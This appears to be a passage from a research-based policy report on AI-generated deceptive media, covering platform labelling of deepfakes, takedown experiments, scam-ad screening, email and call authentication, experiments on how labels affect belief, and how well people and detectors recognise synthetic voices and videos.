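In an upload test, the researchers know which files are synthetic and leave the marks intact. To see what happens with other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from the same four platforms at the end of August 2026. They used new accounts and searched for 20 keywords, 15 on sensitive topics, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and five on AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai".

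Three of the researchers annotated a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They first decided whether somebody had generated or substantially altered the picture or video, and then whether it met the EU's definition of a deepfake. They judged this from the viewpoint of a person with little digital experience who sees the post once at normal speed.

| | Sensitive keywords | AI keywords |
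|---|---|---|
| Posts annotated | 400 | 100 |
| Deepfakes found | 43 (11%) | 32 (32%) |

Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes on sensitive topics (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. Creators may have applied some of those labels themselves, since X and YouTube don't consistently show who applied a label. In the full collection, creators had applied about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. Labels were generally more common on AI content that the researchers found through AI keywords. A person who tags a video "madewithai" is probably willing to declare that it's AI-generated and has little reason to remove the marks. Platforms may therefore label AI content less reliably when the uploader intends to deceive.

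A label can also be hard to see. Across the full collection, 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two taps to open. TikTok and X showed all of theirs directly.

The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few must have been extremely popular. These figures are higher than for a typical deepfake because the researchers sampled what the platforms recommended, and platforms tend to recommend popular posts. But the popular ones matter most for judging the harm. Two to four weeks later, only four of the 75 deepfakes had disappeared, three of them from TikTok.

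The 33% figure is rough. With only 43 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 48% from sampling error alone, and the numbers for single platforms are too small to rank them. Annotators agreed on 79–98% of their main decisions, but agreement corrected for chance was only moderate to substantial. Annotators also required clear visual signs of AI before marking a post as AI-generated, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had marked as authentic or unclear carried an AI label. If the fakes they missed are less likely to be labeled than the ones they caught, the true share of fakes that platforms label is below 33%.

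On the other hand, not all of the 43 deceived anyone or were meant to. The EU's definition covers any realistic image of something that could plausibly exist, whatever the creator intended. Rijsbosch and colleagues found fabricated war footage and deepfake clips hidden inside longer compilations, but a realistic AI picture of an imaginary flood would also count. They also saw clearly stylised pictures of politicians that could do harm without meeting the definition. A platform that wants to reduce deception should therefore not treat the share of labelled deepfakes as its only target.

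Labels are still the cheapest measure against the careless version of case B, in which someone makes a video with an ordinary app and posts it unaltered. If the maker strips the marks or runs an open-weight model, the platform has to rely on classifiers, users' reports and fact-checkers.

### When a report leads to removal

A platform may also fail to act on content that someone has pointed out to it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested this on X with AI-generated nude pictures of five women who didn't exist. They checked with face-recognition software and reverse image searches that the pictures resembled no real person. Ten new accounts posted the five pictures each, making 50 posts. The researchers then posed as the women and reported the posts in two ways:

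- For 25 posts, they claimed that X's users had infringed the woman's copyright. X removed all 25 within 25 hours and temporarily suspended all five accounts.
- For the other 25, they used X's form for non-consensual nudity. X removed none of them in three weeks and took no action against the accounts.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the law. An American statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, required platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice, while the ban on non-consensual nudity was only X's own policy. Detection can't explain the difference, because the pictures were the same and every report included a link to the post.

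There are other possible explanations. The copyright reports contained more information, because X had rejected a shorter version in a preliminary test. X also allows consensual nudity, so a moderator has to decide whether to believe the person who says she didn't consent. But a moderator can't easily verify a copyright claim either, and X accepted 25 of them from people who didn't exist. The experiment covered only one platform and used pictures of young white women, in posts viewed by an average of eight people. A picture that thousands of people had seen might have got a quicker response.

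Copyright complaints are a poor substitute for a proper reporting route. A victim usually owns the copyright only if she took the photograph herself, and if she files a complaint, X forwards her name and street address to the person who posted it. In preliminary tests by Li and colleagues, reporting one copy left the others online, even when the same account had posted them.

American law now gives reports of intimate images similar force. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) tells them to remove duplicates too. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, suggests giving each request a number so that victims can follow its progress. Fines can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual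 nudity removed online?*

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reviewed 16 services as the deadline arrived and found some way to report these images on all but Apple's App Store. Indicator looked at the reporting forms and did not test whether anyone acted on the reports. Repeating the experiment on X would show whether the law has worked there. The law may have less effect on the people who make the images. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums where people generated intimate deepfakes, which found that activity did not fall after new American regulation.

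Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and immunity for mistaken removals push platforms to remove whatever anyone reports. She worries about false reports against sex workers, trans people and political speech. X's response to the invented copyright holders suggests her worry is justified. A platform could reduce the damage by notifying the uploader, keeping a copy and restoring the post if the report turns out to be false.

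For case B, the experiment suggests that a platform's written policy is a weak guide to what it will do, and somebody should test the reporting route before relying on it. Speed matters even more here than for intimate images, which can hurt the victim for years. Li and colleagues cite research in which online content peaked within 30 hours, so a 48-hour deadline for removing a fabricated election video would expire after most of its viewers had seen it.

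### Screening advertisements

A platform has more time and information when a deceiver buys an advertisement. It can review the advertisement before anyone sees it, it has the advertiser's payment details, and it can demand proof of identity. Advertisements are also an important route for investment fraud.

Scam advertisements nevertheless reach many people. *Grandma got her gun* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, describes Meta advertisements for fake permits to carry a concealed gun. These advertisements reached millions of people and often used AI-generated material to deceive older people and veterans. Da Costa's *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Running AI Deepfake Scams* describes another scam, which used a fake endorsement from Cuban, an American businessman, to promote a diabetes treatment.

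Requiring advertisers to disclose AI would do little about this. Resemble AI, which sells both deepfake detection and synthetic voices, examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. Its software flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11, for AI use, and only two of those disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). The company benefits from a high figure, and some flags will be wrong. If its software wrongly flagged 1% of authentic files, that would account for roughly 340 of the 3,379. Still, established brands evidently use AI without disclosing it, so a missing disclosure does not indicate a scam.

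The advertiser's identity and history are more useful. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, counted advertisements for apps that undress people in photographs and found that many came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect. The same check on an advertiser's history would also apply to scam advertisements. In December 2026, the EU reached the preliminary view that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Abdullahi (2026), in *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*, reports that the EU called for better verification of advertisers and easier reporting.

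Platforms also have an incentive to accept scam advertisements, because they earn money from each one. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud, and charged suspected scammers below that level higher prices. By the inequality used earlier for refusals, banning is worthwhile when *p* × *H* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*. At *p* = 0.95, the two sides are equal if *C* is 19 times *H*, so the threshold makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudulent one in business. That is hard to believe when the honest advertiser can appeal and the victims may lose their savings.

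A platform could hold a suspected fraudster's advertisements until that person proved their identity, instead of banning them or charging them a higher price. It could do this to anyone it considered, say, 30% likely to be a fraudster. An honest shop would lose a day or two of advertising, while a fraudster would have to give up or obtain a false identity. Some would obtain one, as banned users of AI services do. The FTC is also considering rules on the systems that choose an advertisement's audience. A system that shows people more of what they have clicked on before can direct scams to the people most likely to fall for them.

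### Filtering mail

In case C, the AI-written phishing email, the mail provider sees the message before the employee does. A typical check goes like this:

1. The receiving server looks up which machines the sender's domain has authorised to send its mail. This standard is called SPF.
2. It verifies a cryptographic signature that the sending server has added to the message, using a standard called DKIM.
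3. It checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches a domain that passed one of those two tests. Under a third standard, DMARC, the owner of the domain can ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.
4. It compares links and attachments with known threats, and may open them in an isolated computer to see what they do.
5. It combines the results with the sender's history and the wording of the message, and then delivers the message, adds a warning, moves it to the spam folder or rejects it.

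AI mainly affects the last step. Filters can recognise a mass mailing because thousands of messages have nearly the same wording, but a language model can easily reword each one. It can also remove the spelling mistakes that used to give some phishing away. It can't make an unauthorised server pass the sender checks, though, and a well-written email still needs a link, an attachment or a request.

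Looking for AI-written text instead would be almost useless for catching phishing. Suppose one email in 1,000 is phishing, and that phishers use AI for 80% of their emails and honest senders for 50% of theirs. A perfect detector of AI text would then flag about 624 honest emails for every phishing email. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar wherever honest senders commonly write with AI.

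The sender checks establish that a message came from the domain it names, but not that the sender is honest. A criminal who registers a domain one letter different from a supplier's can pass all three, and so can one who breaks into the supplier's real account. If the message contains no link and only asks the employee to change a bank account number, the filter has little to examine. It can still warn that the sender is new, or that an outside address is using the name of the firm's director.

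Messages of this kind are typical of business email compromise, which costs victims far more than phishing and spoofing, according to the FBI's figures. So filters probably work best against the less costly crime, though the FBI's categories overlap. A firm should turn on all the sender checks for its own domain to make the domain harder to impersonate, but it should still expect some fraudulent requests to reach its staff.

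False positives are easier to correct in mail than on social media, provided the filter quarantines doubtful messages instead of deleting them. The recipient can look in the spam folder, and the firm's administrator can approve a sender. But the sender often doesn't know that anything went wrong. Forwarding can also make a legitimate message fail the SPF check, because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's list. This is why DMARC accepts a pass from either SPF or DKIM.

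### Authenticating calls

Telephone companies have much less to work with in case A, where a cloned voice asks a clerk for a transfer. In the United States and Canada, they use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to check calling numbers. The caller's company attaches a signed statement to the call, and the recipient's company verifies the signature. The statement gives one of three levels of assurance:

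- **Full:** the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use this number.
- **Partial:** it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number.
- **Gateway:** it knows only where the call entered its network, often from abroad.

This helps if the fraudster fakes the manager's number so that the manager's name appears on the clerk's screen. The call would lack full assurance, and the clerk's telephone company could block it or leave out the "verified" sign. But a missing signature, like a missing watermark, is weak evidence. Older telephone equipment drops the signature, and a genuine call from a manager travelling abroad may arrive with the lowest level of assurance.

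The system doesn't help when a fraudster calls from their own number and says the manager has lost her phone. The man who told Deborah Del Mastro that a cartel had her daughter also called from an unknown number. A fraudster who obtains a number legitimately can get full assurance, and one who calls through an app such as WhatsApp avoids the system.

Telephone companies can also block numbers with suspicious calling patterns, such as thousands of very short calls. This works against automated mass calling, but a fraudster who has cloned one manager's voice may make a single call that looks ordinary. Blocking also catches some honest callers, such as a clinic that rings hundreds of patients in a morning. American rules therefore require companies that block calls to provide a contact for disputing mistakes.

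To do more, the phone company would have to analyse conversations, which would mean monitoring everybody's private calls to find a tiny number of fraudulent ones. Number authentication is cheaper and less intrusive, but it identifies a telephone line, not the person speaking. A clerk who thinks a "verified" label means her manager is calling could be easier to deceive than one who sees no label.

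## Testing whether labels change what people believe

A label such as "AI-generated" describes how a picture was made, but viewers usually want to know whether the event it shows happened, and they have to guess that from the label. To find out how people guess, researchers randomly assign them to see the same posts either with or without labels. Any difference in belief between the groups then comes from the labels or from chance.

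Many of the results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve and a label lowers belief by 0.14 SD, the average viewer who sees the label believes the post about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of viewers who don't see it. A drop of 0.34 SD would move the average viewer to the 37th percentile.

### Labels on false pictures

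*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in late 2023, with 3,223 and 4,356 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Most saw it with a small banner underneath. They rated how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated their belief in the post's claim.

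Every label lowered belief, and blunter wording generally lowered it more. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 SD, "False" by 0.23 SD and "Manipulated" by 0.27 SD, though the difference between "AI-generated" and "False" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label stating that the picture was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 SD.

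The "AI-generated" label had little effect on how likely people said they were to share the post. The change was −0.04 SD in the first experiment and −0.07 SD in the second, and neither is distinguishable from zero. People may share a picture they doubt because it is funny or supports their side, so a label on the fabricated news video in case B could make viewers more sceptical without slowing its spread much.

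Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found no advantage for stronger wording. Among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025, the label "AI-generated" lowered the perceived authenticity of AI pictures by 0.27 SD, and the label "Misleading" lowered it by 0.28 SD. The explanation under both labels mentioned AI, which may have made the labels seem alike.

### Labels on true claims

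All the pictures in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments were misleading, so a participant who distrusted every labelled post would have been right every time. Honest people also use AI, and labels may make readers doubt their posts too.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested the effect of an AI label on 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited through randomly selected postal addresses. Most other experiments on labels rely on volunteers, who may differ from the public. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. This group rated the article's accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale than the other participants did, or about 4% of the scale's range, and was slightly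 less interested in the policy. The label did not measurably change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation.

The label's penalty was 0.16 points smaller among the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. This implies a penalty of roughly 0.08 points with the explanation and 0.24 without it. The survey took place in mid-2024, when many people had heard little about generative AI, so the penalty may be smaller now.

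*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made pictures to separate the effect of a label from the truth of a claim. The 1,354 participants, from the EU and the United States, saw 24 posts, six of each combination. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI picture correctly labelled, and the last saw posts labelled by a system that was wrong about a third of them.

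Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims with AI pictures when the pictures carried a label, and 82.1% when they didn't. In other words, the share of wrong answers fell from 17.9% to 15.1%. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model allow a rough comparison of all four kinds of post:

| Picture | Claim | Example | Odds of a correct answer when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|---|
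| AI-generated | False | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham | Up by about a quarter |
| AI-generated | True | Lady Gaga will appear in the series *Wednesday* | Down by about a fifth |
| Human-made | False | Somebody saw an unknown species in Chernobyl | Down by about a seventh |
| Human-made | True | People tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | No clear change |

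Participants apparently took an "AI-generated" label to mean that a claim was false, and the absence of a label to mean that it was true. Overall, they were slightly worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones with labels than without, though the difference was only just statistically significant. They also relied on the labels when a third of the labels were wrong. Yet they didn't assume the labelling was complete. Even in the group with perfect labelling, 67% thought they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures.

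The doubts about true claims may have been reasonable. Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough real posts that illustrated a true claim with a realistic AI picture, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions. If such posts are rare, a viewer has some reason to suspect one. This would change if news organisations began routinely using AI pictures.

Labels may work differently on text than on pictures. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports an experiment in which Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 write true and false science posts in the style of the Chinese network Weibo. A red notice that the content was AI-generated made the true posts less credible and the false ones more credible. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made false claims with AI pictures less credible. A platform should therefore not assume that a label tested on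 pictures will also work on text.

### The implied truth effect

When only some posts carry a warning, people may trust the unlabelled ones more because they assume somebody has checked them. Researchers call this the *implied truth effect*. It can cancel the benefit of labels even if the extra trust in each unlabelled post is fairly small.

Suppose 300 fake pictures are in circulation and 100 people see each one. A platform labels 100 of the pictures, and the share of viewers who believe those falls by 10 percentage points. That prevents 1,000 cases of someone believing a fake. If belief in the 200 unlabelled fakes rises by 5 points, it creates 1,000 new cases:

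100 × 100 × 10% = 200 × 100 × 5% = 1,000

If a platform labels a share *s* of the fakes, labelling stops reducing overall belief in them once the rise in belief for each unlabelled fake reaches *s* / (1 − *s*) times the fall for each labelled one. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, about a third of deepfakes on sensitive topics carried a platform label. At that share, the gain disappears once the rise is half as large as the fall.

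Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the rise by showing participants twelve posts, six of them with AI pictures. Two groups saw labels on three of those six. These groups rated unlabelled pictures 0.057 SD more authentic than the group without labels did, a rise about a fifth as large as the fall for labelled pictures. An earlier study of fact-checking labels on headlines, by Pennycook and others, found a ratio of about a third. The labels in the example would still prevent 600 cases overall if the ratio were one fifth, or about 330 if it were one third.

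But fakes made without AI don't get an AI label either. Suppose AI produced only half of the false pictures, and the platform labelled a third of those. One false picture in six would then have a label, and the break-even ratio would be (1/6) / (5/6), or one fifth. The ratio Pawelczyk and colleagues measured would be enough to cancel the whole benefit. The ratio from Höltervennhoff and colleagues is worse, because the loss on false claims with human-made pictures was well over half the gain on those with AI pictures.

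There are reasons to be less pessimistic. In the German experiment, the extra trust was clearest for authentic pictures, where it is welcome, and too small to distinguish from zero for unlabelled AI pictures, though the experiment was too small to establish that the two differ. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite a study of headlines by Altay and Gilardi that found no such spillover. A quarter of the posts the German groups saw had labels, and people may draw fewer conclusions from a missing label in a feed where labels are rarer.

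### Viewers who know that a video is fake

A viewer can accept that a video is fake and still be influenced by it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first two, 175 and 275 Americans watched a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. In the third, 223 people in Britain watched a deepfake of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", while others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

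The table gives the percentage who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real video, with noise over the confession | 12% | 10% | Not tested |
| Fake video, no warning | Not tested | 86% | 88% |
| Fake video, general warning | Not tested | 63% | Not tested |
| Fake video, specific warning | 53% | 47% | 56% |
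| Real video, no warning | Not tested | 90% | 83% |
| Real video, general warning | Not tested | 82% | Not tested |
| Real video, false specific warning | Not tested | 66% | 79% |

In the second experiment, the specific warning removed about half of the fake video's influence. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the rest, because about half of the warned participants who recognized the video as fake still relied on it to find the person guilty (54%, 45% and 50% in the three experiments).

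The fictional set-up might explain some of this. John Carter doesn't exist, so participants deciding whether he took a bribe may treat the video as a clue in a story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Most of their groups were also small, with 34 to 75 people seeing the fake video after a specific warning.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, ran two larger experiments with 1,250 British adults each. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a video of a fake witness accusing a local politician of being the driver. Some viewers read a warning that the video was a deepfake and its content probably false. They rated the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but guiltier than people who had seen no video. In the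 second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness sought publicity and had convictions for fraud. This information and the warning together removed only about half of the video's influence.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in a story. If the politician wasn't driving, viewers don't know who was, so they fall back on the only answer they have. If that's right, a correction might work better by explaining what really happened.

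Deepfakes of real politicians have a similar effect on reputations. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and three colleagues conducted in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults. Americans saw either a real speech or a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the Capitol rioters. Dutch participants saw either a real speech or a deepfake in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacked immigrants. Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards, and the damage was greatest among people who had supported them.

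A fact-check straight after the video made people believe it even less, but did nothing to restore the politician's reputation. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, which would be soon enough for an election a month after the video but not for one two days after. The deepfakes also had visible glitches and showed the politicians saying very uncharacteristic things. A subtler deepfake might be more believable, and this experiment does not show how long its effects would last.

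### Real footage that somebody calls fake

Because people know that deepfakes exist, a politician can dismiss an authentic recording as a deepfake. This advantage is known as the *liar's dividend*. Mubarak Ardol made such a claim in Sudan, but most of the commenters Mohamed studied didn't believe him. Experiments suggest that these claims can work on some people.

Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's nothing but a deepfake!*, showed people an authentic political speech with an accusation that it was misinformation or disinformation. The accusation made the speech less credible, and this effect remained three days later among the 788 people who took the second survey. Their policy preferences didn't change. People found the accusation of disinformation less credible than the milder accusation of misinformation, so a politician may do better by raising doubts about a speech than by alleging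 deliberate deception.

Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments also tested false warnings that a real video confession was a deepfake. The warning reduced the share of viewers who relied on the video to find John Carter guilty from 90% to 66%. For the vegan influencer, the share fell only from 83% to 79%, which could be chance. Most viewers in both experiments still trusted the real confession despite the warning. This reliance on video makes fakes hard to neutralise, but it also gives real recordings some protection against false claims that they are fake.

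In these experiments the warning seemed to come from the platform, which has less obvious reason to lie than the politician in the video. A platform that wrongly labels an authentic recording therefore gives a dishonest politician valuable support. Viewers may be unable to correct the mistake by looking at the recording. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces. The brain responses they measured differed according to the label, but not according to whether the face was real.

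General warnings about deepfakes have a similar drawback. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, such warnings made people less willing to rely on both real and fake videos, but no more likely to identify a fake. The researchers recommend avoiding them.

### What honest creators lose by disclosing AI

Creators who disclose that they use AI may lose part of their audience. Carney and colleagues (2026) analysed engagement on TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy, and also ran eight experiments. Disclosure reduced engagement in both the TikTok data and the experiments. The TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*.

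Carney and colleagues found that viewers felt less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Worries about quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain the loss. Disclosures that conveyed more effort reduced it. A singer might therefore do better to write "I drew the storyboard and AI animated it" than to accept a label that says only "AI-generated". The loss also seems to depend on the type of post. *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, by the communications agency Sherlock Communications, reports that a study in *Electronic Markets* found a larger drop for emotional content than for rational content.

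Wittenberg and colleagues found no clear effect of the label "AI-generated" on people's willingness to share misleading posts, but this doesn't establish that labels hurt honest creators more than deceivers. Their first estimate for sharing was compatible with anything from a fall of 0.15 SD to a rise of 0.08 SD, and a survey of a few thousand people could easily miss a loss that shows up in a million TikTok posts.

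Even a small loss gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI. LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, interviewed someone who made finance posts for Instagram and used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit the layout. This creator hadn't disclosed the edits because they seemed minor and viewers might assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. Even if a platform promises not to demote labelled posts, as YouTube does, those posts may lose reach if viewers like them less and the platform's recommendations respond to likes.

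### From a survey to a real feed

The experiments on belief probably overstate how often people notice a label. Spearing and colleagues kept their warning on the screen for at least five seconds, with nothing else to look at. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told the groups with labels about the labelling system in advance. Wittenberg and colleagues used a small banner, and some participants said they had missed it at first, even with only one post to look at. On Instagram, many labels appear only after a tap or two, and a person scrolling through hundreds of posts has little reason to look for them.

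Asking people whether a claim is true makes them think about its truth, which they might not do in a real feed. Their answers about sharing are only predictions of their behaviour. The fakes also came without likes, comments or a friend's recommendation, any of which could outweigh a label.

Surveys are even less useful for measuring what happens over months. People may stop noticing labels, or learn that many fakes are unlabelled and stop trusting any post without a label. Deceivers will also adapt, for instance by switching to tools whose output the platforms don't recognise. A platform could study some of this by hiding labels from a small, randomly chosen group of users and comparing what they share with what everyone else shares. It would have to exclude dangerous fakes from the test, and outside researchers can't run such a test without the platform's cooperation.

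### Choosing the wording and placement

A platform that knows only where a picture came from should just label it "AI-generated". If a fact-checker has also found the claim false, the label should say so. The combined label in Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment reduced belief by 0.34 SD, and stating that the claim is false also keeps honest AI users from getting the same label as deceivers. Vague wording is a poor compromise. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared clear and ambiguous AI labels in simulated feeds with 760 people and found that the ambiguous ones hindered engagement with the content.

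There is less evidence on placement, because these experiments mostly varied the labels' wording and kept their position fixed. But a label can't change anyone's mind if nobody sees it. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* quotes a researcher who thinks discreet labels let platforms meet transparency rules even though users are unlikely to notice them. In Mitrevska and colleagues' experiment, people looked at labelled faces in more, shorter glances but spent no longer on them overall. A label beside the picture may therefore take some attention away from it, which is unwelcome for an artist but useful when the picture shows a fabricated atrocity.

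More detail in a label helps some readers. LeeYouk and Karahalios built a feed that showed which parts of a picture AI had changed and why, and tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers. Viewers used the details to judge posts, but they didn't always trust a picture when they approved of its disclosure. This distinction is sensible, since a creator can be open about how they made a misleading picture.

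For a fabricated video of a bombing, the best-supported design is a notice, shown before the video plays, stating that AI generated it and that no bombing took place. If reporters know what did happen there that day, the notice should include that too, although these experiments did not test such an explanation. A candidate's authorised translation needs only a line under the video stating that AI translated the speech and the candidate approved it.

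## Deciding what recipients should verify

Nobody can put a label on a live phone call, and many fakes arrive in private messages without one. The recipient then has to choose between judging whether AI made the voice, picture or text and finding out whether the claim is true or the request genuine. In case A, the clerk can listen for signs that the manager's voice is a clone, or she can ring the manager and ask about the transfer.

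Knowing whether a caller's voice is synthetic doesn't tell a clerk whether to make the payment the caller requests. A real manager with ALS may speak through a synthetic copy of their own voice, and a fraudster may imitate the manager without using AI. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) adds that even a perfect detector prevents no fraud if its warning comes after the payment or the recipient ignores it. It proposes scoring a defence on the share of frauds it stops before the victim complies and the share of honest conversations it leaves alone.

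### How well people recognise synthetic media

Müller and Choong (*Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 2026) ran the largest listening test so far, an online game in which 1,768 people judged voices from 138 systems. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025) used voice clones from the commercial service ElevenLabs. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, 2025) tested Americans on real and AI-generated images, including fakes that had gone viral. Liang, Ma and colleagues (*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, 2026) showed 20 reviewers silent clips of wars, disasters and other crises.

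| Study | Material | Synthetic items recognised | Real items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | Voices | 71% | 64% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 61% | 67% |
| Geissler and colleagues, untrained group | Images | 61% | 84% |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis videos | 60% | 72% |

According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), people often do no better than chance, which would be about 50% in either column. These results are a little better, but still too unreliable a basis for authorising a payment. Some material is easier to recognise. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people recognised 85% of portraits from two older generators, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Output from newer tools can be much harder to recognise. Liang and colleagues' reviewers recognised 76% of the videos from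 one open-weight generator, OmniWeaving, but only 41% of those from the hosted Seedance 2.0.

Müller and Choong think that listeners increasingly distrust real speech. In 2021, players of the same game recognised about 73% of both real and fake voices. By 2026, players recognised nearly as many fakes but only 64% of the real voices. However, the recordings had also changed, and the newer real ones may have been harder to judge. Listeners did worse than average on fakes from commercial services, the tools a scammer is most likely to use, recognising only 61% of them.

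The clerk's task is slightly different, because she has to judge whether the voice belongs to somebody she knows. Barrington and colleagues played people pairs of recordings without mentioning AI, and listeners judged a clone and its source to be the same person about 80% of the time. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested the voices of public figures and found that listeners matched clones to their sources 59% of the time, nearly as often as they matched two genuine recordings of one person (69%).

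Familiarity with her manager's voice may not help the clerk much, even though she presumably talks to her manager every week and most of these listeners didn't know the voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants correctly identified a clone of the voice of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases.

People may also listen for the wrong things. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had AI voices and human speakers read the same scam scripts, and 22 listeners classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly. The listeners took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human, but the researchers had written the same "um"s into both versions. The study used only four voices, so the score may reflect those voices more than listeners' general ability. The listeners were also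 calm and knew that some of the clips were fake, advantages that a parent who hears her daughter sobbing would not have.

### Software on new generators and compressed files

Software can detect fake voices much more accurately than people can. Müller and Choong's detector classified 94.5% of the clips in their game correctly, though its accuracy fell to about 84% on two of the newer types of generator. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper from a company that sells detectors, reports three errors in 4,524 files on a test whose answers the organisers keep private.

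Audio deepfake detectors may work less well on phone calls than on clean test files. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) explains that detectors learn subtle cues from clean recordings, but phone networks and messaging apps distort or erase those cues when they compress the sound. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found a sharper loss with compression methods that use neural networks than with older ones such as MP3. Raza also considers it an open problem how much of a live call a detector should process before it gives a result, and how many false alarms it would then raise.

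Video detectors seem to perform worse. Liang and colleagues took 1,830 real clips of crises and gave the first frame of each, with a description, to nine video generators. They ran seven established detectors on the results, setting each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the real clips. The detectors caught an average of 3% to 8% of the fakes, depending on the generator, compared with the 5% that flagging videos at random at the same rate would have caught.

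The same detectors had mostly done well on older tests. One reason for such failures is that a detector can learn a pattern in its training examples that has little to do with whether a video is AI-generated. Skyra, a newer detector that Liang and colleagues also tested, caught 34% of one generator's videos when their lengths varied and 96% when they all lasted about five seconds. In Skyra's training data, videos that ended at exactly five seconds were unevenly split between real and fake, so it had probably learned to use the end time as a cue. When the researchers gave it frame numbers instead of times, the advantage for five-second clips almost disappeared.

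Reposting makes detection harder still. Liang and colleagues simulated it by re-encoding the videos, halving their dimensions, cutting them to eight frames a second and adding a news badge. The average share of fakes caught by five configurations of the newer detectors fell from 46% to 1.4%. Re-encoding alone lowered it to 30%, and then adding the badge, which didn't alter the scene, halved it. Most platforms don't degrade videos as much as cutting them to eight frames a second does. These were also research tools, and a commercial video detector might do better.

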